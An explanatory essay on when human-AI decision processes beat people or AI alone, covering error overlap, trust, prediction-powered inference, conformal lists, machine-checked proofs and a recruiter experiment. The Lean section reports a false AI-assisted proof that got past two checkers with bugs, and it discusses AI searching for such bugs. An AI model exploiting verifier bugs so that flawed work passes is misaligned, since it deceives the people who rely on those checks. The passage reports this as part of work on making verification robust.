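People can do better than random double reading without an AI. Anna could ask Ben to look at the cases she felt least sure about. If her doubts are a decent guide to her errors, this would work better than giving him a random third of the cases, and the AI would have to be right more than 60% of the time to match it.

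The gain from the 60% AI is also easy to lose. In the 440 disputed cases, the AI is right only 120 times, or 27%, because Anna is usually right. Each time Ben copies the AI's answer instead of reading the scan, the chance of a right answer drops from 80% to 27%. If he does this in about 14% of the disputed cases, or 61 scans, the gain disappears. If he does it every time, the process is only as accurate as the AI alone. Fourteen per cent is low compared with the specialists who judged bowel growths, who abandoned right answers more than a third of the time when the AI was wrong. A hospital could reduce this risk by not telling Ben which answer came from the AI, or by showing him neither answer until he has given his own.

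### Putting a price on the gain

Ferrario and colleagues propose a measure that sets the benefit of a human-AI process against the work it takes. With L for the number of errors, as before, they define

gross gain = min( L(person), L(AI) ) − L(process)

net gain = gross gain − price × cost

The cost can be measured in minutes, money or, as here, extra readings. The price is the smallest improvement the institution will accept for one unit of cost. Anna alone makes 200 errors, the 60% AI makes 400 and the process makes 168, so the gross gain is 32 errors. The cost is 440 readings. If the hospital accepts one avoided error for every 20 extra readings, the price is 0.05 and the net gain is 32 − 22 = 10. If it requires one for every ten, the price is 0.1 and the net gain is 32 − 44 = −12, and Ferrario and colleagues would call the gain inefficient.

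They suggest setting the price from an existing policy, by analogy with the thresholds that health economists use, or by consulting experts and the people affected. In each case, they want the institution to publish the price and the reasons for it. This is sensible because a hospital that chose the price after seeing the results could make almost any gain look efficient.

However, the measure compares the process with Anna alone or the AI alone, not with Anna, Ben and Carla together. Under the same formula, the doctors' scheme without an AI also avoids 32 errors and requires 440 readings. A positive net gain can therefore come entirely from the extra human work.

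A simple remedy is to give each extra reading a weight in the formula no lower than the number of errors it would prevent, on average, without an AI. Double reading all 1,000 cases takes 1,320 extra readings and prevents 96 errors, or about one error per 14 extra readings. With that weight, the net gain is about −36 errors for the coin toss, zero for the 60% AI and +36 for the 70% AI. The sign of the net gain then shows whether the AI contributes anything.

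### What happens when errors overlap

So far, the errors have been independent. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the formula for when they are not. If two parties have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + ρ × √( *e*₁(1 − *e*₁) × *e*₂(1 − *e*₂) )

The correlation, ρ, is zero when the errors are independent and positive when the two tend to be wrong on the same cases. For Radpour's researcher and AI, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 0.08 + 0.196ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, they jointly miss almost 14% of hazards instead of 8%, which removes about half the benefit of combining them. At 0.61, the AI misses every hazard the researcher misses, so combining them has no benefit.

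The second-reader procedure is more fragile because Ben sees only the cases where Anna and the AI disagree, so he can't catch errors they share. With the 60% AI, the gain disappears at a correlation of only 0.27 between Anna's errors and the AI's. At that point the AI is wrong on two thirds of Anna's errors, compared with two fifths if the errors were independent. Overlap of this size is quite plausible. The Stockholm software for brain bleeds caught far fewer of the first reader's misses than it would have if the errors had been independent.

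Doctors' errors overlap too, however, and this can favour the AI, because Ben and Carla are less useful as a check on Anna if they find the same scans difficult. If some scans are hard for every doctor, any two doctors' errors might have a correlation of 0.2, while the AI's errors remain independent of theirs. Under a standard model of such overlap (the beta-binomial, in which each scan has its own difficulty), the 60% AI with 440 second readings then gives 82.6%, compared with about 81.8% for the same 440 readings without the AI. A hospital might therefore get more from a mediocre program whose mistakes are unlike its doctors' than from a better one that tends to err on the same scans as they do.

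With Anna and Ben still at 80% accuracy and the AI at 60%, the accuracy of the final answer depends heavily on how often they make mistakes on the same cases. If no two of them are ever wrong on the same case, the final answer is always right. If Anna and Ben are never wrong together but the AI is wrong whenever either of them is, the final answer is right only 60% of the time, far worse than either doctor alone.

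### The no free lunch theorem

Even if Anna and the AI gave better information about each case by stating how likely a fracture was, no rule for deciding which of them to believe could be guaranteed to solve this problem. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*.

In this setting, two or more parties each give a probability that the answer to a yes/no question is yes. Each party's probabilities are *calibrated*, which means that the answer is yes in exactly 70% of the cases to which the party gives 70%. A collaboration rule turns the parties' probabilities into a single yes or no, for example by averaging them, taking a majority vote or following whoever is most confident. The goal is to make as few errors as possible.

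Peng and colleagues call a rule *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party in every possible setting. This definition does not depend on how much accuracy the task requires, so if one party is no better than a coin toss, a reliable rule could be wrong half the time. Reliability is also a much weaker requirement than complementarity, which requires the process to be more accurate than the best party.

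Even so, the theorem states that every reliable rule is "non-collaborative", meaning that it always uses the same party's answer, except when a party is certain. Any rule that sometimes uses the person's answer and sometimes the AI's will do worse than both in some settings.

A small example shows how this can happen. Here are 17 cases:

| Cases | Right answer | Person's estimate | AI's estimate | Average |
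|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | No | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 12 | No | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Both parties are calibrated. The AI gives each of the 15 cases a 20% chance of yes, and three are yes. The person gives 60% to five cases, which include those three. Following the person means answering yes to those five, which produces two errors. Following the AI means always answering no, which produces three. Averaging the estimates or following the more confident party also means always answering no and produces the same three errors.

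If we add 17 more cases in which the person and the AI swap places, the person and the AI each make five errors over all 34 cases, and each rule makes six. In ten of the 34 cases, either the person or the AI gives 60%, and whoever does is right in six of the ten. Both rules answer no every time, so they overrule that party in all ten.

The general proof works in much the same way. A rule that doesn't always follow the person must overrule them at some pair of estimates. Peng and colleagues construct a batch of cases in which overruling the person is a mistake and the rule does no better than the AI. They then construct a second batch with the person and the AI swapped. When the batches are combined, the rule does worse than both the person and the AI. This construction is always possible because calibration fixes how often the answer is yes when the person gives 60%, but not how often it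 is yes when the person gives 60% *and* the AI gives 20%. The answer is yes in every case with that combination in the table, but it could be no in every such case at another hospital.

The exception is a party that is certain. When a calibrated party gives a probability of 0% or 100%, it is never wrong, so it is safe to follow whatever anyone else thinks. This suggests a protocol in which one party makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. An unreliable AI could do the correcting. A program may be poor at choosing medicines and still be right every time it objects to a dose a hundred times the maximum. But being 95% sure isn't enough, because the cases in which the doctor disagrees may be mostly the 5% in which the program is wrong. Certainty is also hard to establish, since a program that has been right 300 times in a row could still have an error rate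 of around 1%.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't imply that collaboration usually fails. Averaging may work well in most hospitals, though each party's calibration alone isn't enough to tell. The result also depends on measuring performance by counting errors. If the process instead reports a probability and we score it by its squared distance from the truth, the average never scores worse than the worse of the two estimates. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers, where an AI could offer a set of likely answers instead of one.

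The procedure with Anna, Ben and the AI is a majority vote in which Ben votes only when his vote matters. Peng and colleagues show that majority voting, among other rules, has no guarantee. It worked in the example because we assumed the errors were independent.

### What one has to know to be sure of a gain

Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of knowledge that successful methods of combining predictions rely on. One is knowing that the parties' errors are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 assumes this independence when it shows that a majority vote is more accurate than a single juror if each juror is right more often than not. But nobody can guarantee that a doctor and an AI err independently, particularly if the AI learned from doctors' diagnoses.

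The other is data on how the parties perform together. A hospital can record the doctor's opinion, the AI's output and the eventual diagnosis, and then work out which party is the better guide for each combination. In the 34 cases above, the hospital would soon learn from such a record that 60% from one party and 20% from the other means yes. This is demanding, because the hospital needs enough cases of each combination and has to start again when the software changes.

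Even a good combined predictor can mislead someone who looks at only one party's predictions. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) proves that a combined predictor need not stay calibrated with respect to the person's predictions. For instance, among the cases to which the doctor gave 60%, the combined estimates could be too high or too low on average. Calibrating the AI within groups defined by both the person's and the AI's predictions can prevent this, but that again requires data on the two together.

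Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a case between full knowledge and none. A scientist can easily ask a language model to forecast a thousand experiments and compare the forecasts with her own. Finding out who was right means running the experiments, which is expensive. She therefore knows how the two sets of forecasts relate to each other but not how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth. Byun and Wilder ask when she can be sure that using the AI will reduce her average squared error. In their basic model, where all errors follow a bell curve, she can be sure exactly when

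γ < δ × (share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise)

Here δ is the lowest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth that she considers possible, and γ is the highest covariance between her errors and the AI's that she can't rule out. If she knows that the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, γ is zero or negative. Then any positive δ is enough, so even a very weak AI is certain to help if she gives it a small enough weight. If the errors may be positively related, the AI is certain to help only if it is better or her own forecasts are worse. A good forecaster therefore has little to gain from a weak AI that may share her mistakes.

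Byun and Wilder then measured how closely the errors of OpenAI's GPT-5 models correlate with human errors. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation was 0.96. Some of this is unavoidable, since an event that surprises everyone counts as an error for both. On forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22.

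They also tried to reduce the overlap by changing the AI's instructions. Most changes made little difference, but telling the AI to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation on the social science experiments from 0.22 to −0.34. This made the AI's own forecasts worse, raising their squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but it slightly improved the combined forecasts, whose error fell from 0.00510 to 0.00490. The best use of the human forecasts alone had an error of 0.00524.

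### When the person does the combining

The rules so far combine the answers mechanically, but in many hospitals and offices a person sees the AI's answer and then decides how much weight to give it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) divides the effect of the AI's answer on the person's decisions into two parts. The first is the value the answer would add to what the person already knows if they used it perfectly. The second is a penalty for using it imperfectly. The AI makes decisions worse when the penalty is larger than the value.

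An AI's value to a person can be quite different from its value alone. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and doctors treat a patient only if the disease is more likely than not. A positive result from the AI multiplies the odds of disease by 50, which raises the probability to about 5%, so about 19 in 20 of its alarms are false. Used alone, the AI is worthless because it would never justify treatment. A suspicious finding by the doctor, also worth a factor of 50, would not justify treatment either. If the two are independent, together they raise the probability to about 71%, so the AI's result would change the doctor's decision.

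If the doctor's finding and the AI's result rest on the same shadow on the same scan, multiplying them counts that shadow twice. Amin and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect*. Someone who makes it can do worse with an informative AI than without one. Extra information never makes a perfect reasoner's decisions worse on average, because they can always ignore a useless signal.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, develop this into a model with three main quantities. The person and the AI each hold a number of cues, or pieces of evidence, about a yes/no question. *Capability* measures how informative all of a party's cues are together, and it determines how often that party is right alone. *Overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. *Trust* is the weight that the person puts on the AI's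 evidence, where 1 means taking it at face value. A person who neglects the overlap adds up the evidence as

total evidence = own evidence + trust × AI's evidence

and answers yes if the total points that way. Depending on the three quantities, one of three arrangements is the most accurate:

- In the region of *complementarity*, the person with the AI does best.
- In the region of *impairment*, the person alone does best, because the double-counting does more harm than the AI's new evidence does good.
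- In the region of *automation*, the AI alone does best, because the person's imperfect weighting spoils its evidence.

As overlap increases, complementarity becomes possible only for a narrower range of AI capability. The AI helps the person if

AI's capability ÷ person's capability > (trust + 2 × overlap − 2) ÷ trust

We can apply this to Anna and the 60% AI if she now sees the AI's evidence and decides by herself. In the model, an AI that is right 60% of the time has about 9% of the capability of a person who is right 80% of the time. Taking the AI's evidence at face value harms Anna once she already has more than 55% of its cues. Giving it half weight harms her only above 77%. Giving the AI's evidence less weight can protect a person because it reduces the weight of whatever Anna counts twice, though it doesn't correct the double-counting.

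Overlap changes Anna's accuracy only slightly here. With full trust, she would be right 81.0% of the time with no overlap and 79.4% with 90% overlap. A weak AI has little effect in this model because its output shows exactly how weak its evidence is. Real systems may be overconfident. Suppose the AI exaggerates its evidence fivefold, displaying 92% where it should display 62%. If Anna takes this at face value, the effect is the same as placing a trust of 5 in a well-calibrated AI, and her accuracy falls to 75% even with no overlap. If she discounts the AI to a fifth, her accuracy returns to 81.0%. An unreliable AI's overconfidence can therefore reduce accuracy more than double-counting does, and trusting the AI less is a reasonable defence against both.

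A person who discounts a strong AI too heavily wastes most of its evidence, so the AI doesn't have to be as capable before it would do better alone. The best level of trust therefore depends on the AI's capability and the overlap, and neither "trust the AI more" nor "trust it less" can be right in every case. The model treats the person's own evidence as fixed, whereas in a model by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua people put in less effort when the AI is better.

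### Estimates from ChatBench

Kong and colleagues estimated their model with ChatBench, a public dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer and rated their confidence, saw a language model's response, and answered again. The response came from either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. Kong and colleagues used the 2,199 pairs of answers, from 315 workers, in which the AI had recommended a definite option.

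Overall, accuracy rose from 61.2% before the workers saw the AI's response to 82.4% afterwards. The two models compare as follows:

| Model | AI alone | Workers with the AI | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | Automation |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | Border of complementarity and automation |

With GPT-4o, the workers' final answer was right and the AI's wrong in 51 cases, while the reverse happened in 89. With Llama, the counts were 74 and 66, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So even with the weaker model, there is no clear evidence of complementarity.

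The workers gave the AI's evidence only about 0.29 of the weight a perfect reasoner would have given it. They also responded similarly to both models, although one was about ten points more accurate. This counts against the idea that people will check a weak AI more carefully, although each worker used only one model and so couldn't compare them directly.

Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's based on the worker's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. A likely reason is that the workers could read the AI's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong, while the rule used only confidence and usual accuracy. People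 can therefore judge when to trust a weak AI better than a rule that relies on its average accuracy, at least if the AI shows its reasoning.

The estimates of overlap are less certain. Kong and colleagues' preferred method gives 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, with the most overlap in mathematics and almost none in moral reasoning. Another of their methods gives 48% and 37%, which reverses the order of the two models. There is also little evidence in the data of how much the workers allowed for overlap, though the data do rule out that they ignored it completely.

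For an unreliable AI, the model's most important prediction is that a weak AI can make people perform worse and that distrust can protect them. ChatBench can't test this prediction because both of its AIs were too capable. In the model, an AI at least as capable as the person never makes the person perform worse, however much they trust it, and even Llama, the weaker of the two AIs, was right far more often than the workers were without help.

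## Procedures whose guarantee holds however poor the predictor is

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg's theorem rules out a guarantee when all we know is that the person and the AI are each calibrated. Some procedures have a guarantee because they also use a random sample of cases with known answers or a complete check of the AI's work. A bad AI wastes effort in these procedures but can't invalidate the guarantee. However, the guarantee may cover less than the decision people care about.

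### Correcting the AI's labels with a random sample

Suppose a health authority wants to know what share of its 10,500 patient records mention a fall. An AI labels all of them, and people read 500 chosen at random. The AI marks 30% of the 10,000 unread records as positive. In the 500 that people read, the AI marks 29% and the readers find 20%. The AI therefore overcounts by nine points in the sample, and probably by about as much in the rest:

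corrected share = 30% − (29% − 20%) = 21%

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this method for many kinds of statistic in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator, as Song, Kluger and colleagues point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026).

The estimate is right on average for any AI, because the formula adds the AI's average once and subtracts it once, and random sampling makes the two values equal apart from chance. If an AI marked every record positive, the estimate would be 100% − (100% − 20%) = 20%, the same figure the readers found by themselves.

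The method also gives a margin of error. In large samples, the range it marks out contains the true share about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √( variance of the AI's errors ÷ 500 + variance of the AI's labels ÷ 10,000 )

The margin depends on how much the AI's errors vary, not on how large they are. After the correction, an AI that overstated every patient's blood pressure by exactly ten points would be as useful for estimating the average as a perfect one.

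If the errors vary a lot, the margin can be wider than if people had ignored the AI. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem with a tuning weight:

estimate = readers' average + weight × (AI's average on unread records − AI's average on read records)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 removes the AI's influence entirely. The weight that makes the margin smallest is

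weight = covariance of the AI's and readers' labels ÷ ( variance of the AI's labels × (1 + read records ÷ unread records) )

The covariance is positive if the AI tends to mark the same records as the readers, and zero if its labels are unrelated to theirs. To see the effect, compare three AIs that each mark 145 of the 500 read records, of which 100 really mention a fall:

| Falls the AI marks (of 100) | False alarms | Margin at weight 1 | Tuning weight | Margin with tuning |
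|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | ±2.7 points | 0.64 | ±2.3 points |
| 70 | 75 | ±4.0 points | 0.37 | ±3.2 points |
| 29 | 116 | ±5.4 points | 0 | ±3.5 points |

The readers alone would have a margin of ±3.5 points. The AI in the bottom row marks records at random, so it gets no weight and does no harm. The AI in the middle row misses 30 falls, and more than half of its alarms are false. Even so, adding its labels to 500 readings gives the authority the precision of about 620 readings. An unreliable AI therefore contributes to a reliable process, and nobody has to decide in advance how far to trust it. If an AI is systematically misleading, its weight becomes negative and the formula uses its labels in reverse.

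In simulations by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, the tuned method performed about as well as human labels alone when the AI's predictions were very noisy. They also tried it on satellite data about deforestation in 1,596 regions of the Amazon. When people had labelled most of the regions, the tuned method did better than human labels alone, and the original method did worse.

The guarantee that tuning never hurts holds only for large samples, because the weight is itself an estimate. Song and colleagues cite a result showing that, when the data follow a bell curve, the tuned method beats human labels alone only if the correlation between the AI's predictions and the truth exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of labelled cases. This threshold is about 0.04 with 500 cases and 0.24 with 20.

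People must still draw the sample at random. If readers set aside the illegible records, and the AI overcounts by only two points on the legible ones, the corrected share will be 28% instead of 21%. The AI's developers must also not have trained it on the sampled records, or its errors on them will look too small. Song and colleagues show with data on house prices that this mistake makes the margins too narrow. They warn that people can rarely detect either problem from the data, so the authority has to rely on how it designed the study.

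The formula also treats the readers' labels as the truth. If readers overlook a quarter of the falls, the estimate will be too low however good the AI is. If they see the AI's labels first and accept half of its surplus alarms, the overcount will appear to be 4.5 points and the corrected share will be 25.5%. Automation bias can therefore defeat the correction, and the simplest protection is to hide the AI's labels from the readers.

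Even when everything goes well, the guarantee covers only the overall share. The authority could use the 21% to budget for preventing falls, but the AI's label on any one patient's record is as unreliable as before.

### Lists that usually contain the right answer

*Conformal prediction* gives a list of possible answers for each case instead of just one. The lists contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%, a property called coverage.

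Suppose an AI ranks ten possible skin conditions for each patient. The clinic takes 99 earlier patients with known diagnoses and records where the AI ranked the correct diagnosis for each. It sorts these 99 positions from best to worst and looks at the 90th. If that is position three, the clinic shows the doctor the AI's top three conditions for every new patient.

If a new patient comes from the same population as the 99, that patient is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so there is at least a 90% chance that the right diagnosis is no further down the AI's ranking than it was for the 90th of the earlier patients. This argument doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy. In practice, the method usually uses the AI's numerical scores instead of positions, so lists can be shorter for clear cases than for doubtful ones.

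A poor AI produces long lists. If it ranks the conditions at random, the list will need nine or all ten to reach 90% coverage. If it always ranks the right condition last, the list must contain all ten, and the doctor learns nothing from it.

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed requiring experts to choose from such a list, so that they don't have to judge when to trust the AI. A shorter list is easier to choose from but more likely to leave out the right answer. In simulations, the lists could make experts more accurate, and this did not depend much on the accuracy of the underlying AI.

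But a guarantee for the list is not a guarantee for the decision. If the doctor must choose from the list, then

final accuracy = coverage × doctor's accuracy when the list contains the right answer

With 90% coverage, final accuracy cannot exceed 90%. A doctor who is right 80% of the time alone must be right in 89% of the cases where the list contains the right answer to do as well as before. A list of two or three conditions might make that possible. But a useless AI could also meet the coverage guarantee by leaving out one of the ten conditions at random. The doctor would then lose the right answer in a tenth of the cases and gain almost nothing in the others, so accuracy would fall to between 72% and 74%, which is worse than the doctor alone.

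The clinic could avoid this by choosing the coverage level that makes its doctors most accurate. With a useless AI, the best list contains every condition, which has the same effect as a tuning weight of zero. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) gives an efficient way to find this level. The method assumes that shortening a list never hurts an expert as long as the right answer stays on it. But it requires data on what experts decide when they see the lists, so the clinic is testing the whole human-AI process rather than relying on coverage alone.

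*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that conformal lists are often not the best lists for experts. The best list depends on which answers the expert confuses. For example, a doctor might easily tell eczema from melanoma but often mistake a harmless mole for melanoma. Leaving the mole off the list helps this doctor more than leaving off eczema, even if the AI ranks the mole higher than eczema.

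Doctors might object to a rule that forbids an answer they are sure of. De Toni and colleagues describe a large experiment that compared this rule with one that let people choose answers outside the list. People with that freedom sometimes found the right answer when the list had left it out, but they more often gave a wrong answer when the list contained the right one. This suggests that the freedom is less valuable than it sounds. However, some of those wrong answers may also have been on the list, so people could have made the same mistakes under the stricter rule.

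Another approach starts with the person's own list of possible answers and uses the AI to improve it. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* aims for an AI that rarely removes a right answer the person included and often adds one the person missed. The combined lists did better than the person's or the AI's alone, but someone still has to choose an answer from them.

Coverage is also an average over all patients. If nine in ten patients have common conditions and their lists are right 95% of the time, total coverage is 90% even if the lists for patients with rare conditions are right only 45% of the time. A doctor who treats mostly rare conditions would then get coverage well below 90%. If the clinic's patients change, the clinic needs a new sample of patients with known diagnoses.

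### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can check an AI's answer completely. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

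The small program that checks Lean proofs, known as the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The certificate therefore doesn't depend on Claude's record in mathematics. Claude could have failed a thousand times before it found this proof, and the failures would have used only time and computing power. However, an AI's failure to find a proof doesn't show that the conjecture is false.

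People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. A post on the mathematics blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This fails because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version in Lean, but a different mistake might turn a hard conjecture into an easy one, and the kernel would accept a proof of the easy version.

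For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was small. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, well before the proof existed, and experts had examined the statement carefully. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

Other statements are harder to check. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The post also examines 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. A reader who knew only that a paper "comes with Lean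 code" could easily make the mistake of assuming that the code covers the main theorem.

A Lean proof of a theorem also doesn't show that a written proof of the same theorem is sound. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a short proof that factorised a polynomial wrongly and asked it to write the argument in Lean. It produced a correct proof with the right factors, which confirmed the theorem but not the original argument. They found similar differences between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and its Lean code. One estimate in the paper requires four additional derivatives, while the closest one in the code requires five. They conclude that the code can't show that the paper is right, but they don't claim that it is wrong.

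The proof checker also needs to be checked. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separate checker, both accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the two programs had different bugs and the false proof exploited both. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving the bug report.

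Two checkers with unrelated bugs should rarely accept the same false proof by accident, but this doesn't hold if a person or an AI searches for a proof that gets past both. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubted that additional checkers are worthwhile and knew of no case where one had caught an error the kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a cybersecurity AI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel and that a second checker, nanoda, caught all of them. Although these mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs rather than from published proofs, they show that a second checker can help.

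Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proof of correctness. Claude wrote the first of these, con-leche, closely supervised by the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that con-leche's proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. The software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could still have bugs, so there is also a translation into a different programming language. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

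The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed all of these checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports that a shorter version of about 76,000 lines passed six checkers. He is writing an explanation for human readers, but the 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. So mathematicians could be sure the Riemann hypothesis was true before they had a full explanation of why in ordinary mathematical language.

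### Why most expert decisions have no such guarantee

The first two procedures need a random sample of cases with known answers, and the third needs a complete check of the AI's output. Neither is available for most decisions by doctors, lenders or officials.

The cases with known answers are rarely a random sample. Doctors usually send a mole for biopsy because they or the AI found it suspicious, so confirmed diagnoses are weak evidence about the moles that nobody suspected. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans. In other fields, the "known" answer is another expert's opinion, so even a random sample can guarantee only agreement with that expert, not accuracy.

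A complete check requires an exact statement of what makes an answer right and a test that takes less work than finding the answer without the AI. Mathematicians have both, but nobody can state "this patient needs surgery" precisely enough for a computer to verify it from the medical record. A biopsy can settle what a mole is, but a clinic that biopsied every mole would not need the AI's opinion.

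A clinic could get the missing random sample by biopsying 500 moles regardless of how they looked. Most of those patients would get a scar only to provide data, and few would agree to it.

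## Experiments that vary the accuracy of the AI

Where no guarantee exists, a process with an unreliable AI depends on people to check the AI's output. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that an AI's low reliability can make people check more. Researchers can test this by giving similar people the same task with AIs of different accuracy. They need to measure both how much people check and how often they decide correctly, because someone who checks more may still miss an error.

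### An experiment with recruiters

In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to decide whether each candidate was good enough at mathematics to deserve an interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

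Each recruiter randomly received one of three AIs or none. One AI was right about 75% of the time and another about 85%. The third was always right, because it reported the survey's test result. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy, and the recruiters could also check it. They assessed four applications without the AI and eight with it, and learned after each one whether they had decided correctly. Only the remaining 32 applications, which came without feedback, counted towards the results. Dell'Acqua left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

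These are the results, with each AI's estimated effect added to the average for recruiters without one:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted score (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer per application than recruiters without an AI, who took 20 seconds. But they did not open significantly more sections of each application, which was Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort. The extra time shrank from about 12 seconds in the first half of the scored applications to 8 in the second.

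It is much less clear that recruiters with the weaker AI made better decisions. They were right one percentage point more often than recruiters with the 85% AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* was about 0.5). The confidence-weighted score rewards people for being sure when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. On this score, their advantage was borderline significant, with a *p* of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on which characteristics of the recruiters Dell'Acqua adjusted for. He attributes most of the advantage to experienced recruiters, but the groups are too small to establish this.

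The figures for followed advice are also odd. If recruiters who are right 72% of the time ignore an AI that is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent of the AI's, they will agree with it by chance in about 61% of cases. The recruiters with the weaker AI followed it in only 53%. Either they deliberately went against its advice, or Dell'Acqua counted "following" more strictly than simple agreement. We therefore can't read the fall from 74% to 53% as a direct measure of independent thinking.

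Recruiters were told in the instructions that the perfect AI was right in more than 99% of cases, but they still overruled it in about 15% and were wrong each time.

### The effort model

Dell'Acqua expected the weaker AI to do better because of a simple model of effort. In the model, the AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. The scores follow these distributions:

- strong candidates: density *a* × *s*^(*a* − 1)
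- weak candidates: density *a* × (1 − *s*)^(*a* − 1)

The number *a* is the AI's precision. When *a* is 1, strong and weak candidates are equally likely to get any given score, so the AI is useless. As *a* grows, strong candidates' scores move towards 1 and weak candidates' scores towards 0. If half the candidates are strong and the AI recommends everyone who scores above ½, it is right with probability 1 − (½)^*a*. This is 75% when *a* is 2 and 85% when *a* is about 2.7.

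The recruiter sees the score and works out the probability *P* that the candidate is strong. The recruiter can then accept the AI's verdict or examine the application, which costs effort worth *C*. A right decision is worth 1, and the model assumes that examining the application always reveals the right answer. It is therefore worth making the effort exactly when

*C* < *P* < 1 − *C*

In other words, the recruiter examines an application when the risk of following the AI is greater than the cost of looking. A more precise AI produces more extreme probabilities, so the recruiter looks at fewer applications and corrects fewer of the AI's errors. Here is what the model gives for two levels of cost:

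| Cost of effort | AI's accuracy alone | Applications examined | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 40% | 9.0% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 20% | 7.1% |

Dell'Acqua's theorem states only that a more precise AI *can* result in worse decisions. In the table, the weaker AI leads to fewer errors when looking takes the human little effort, but the better AI does when looking takes a lot.

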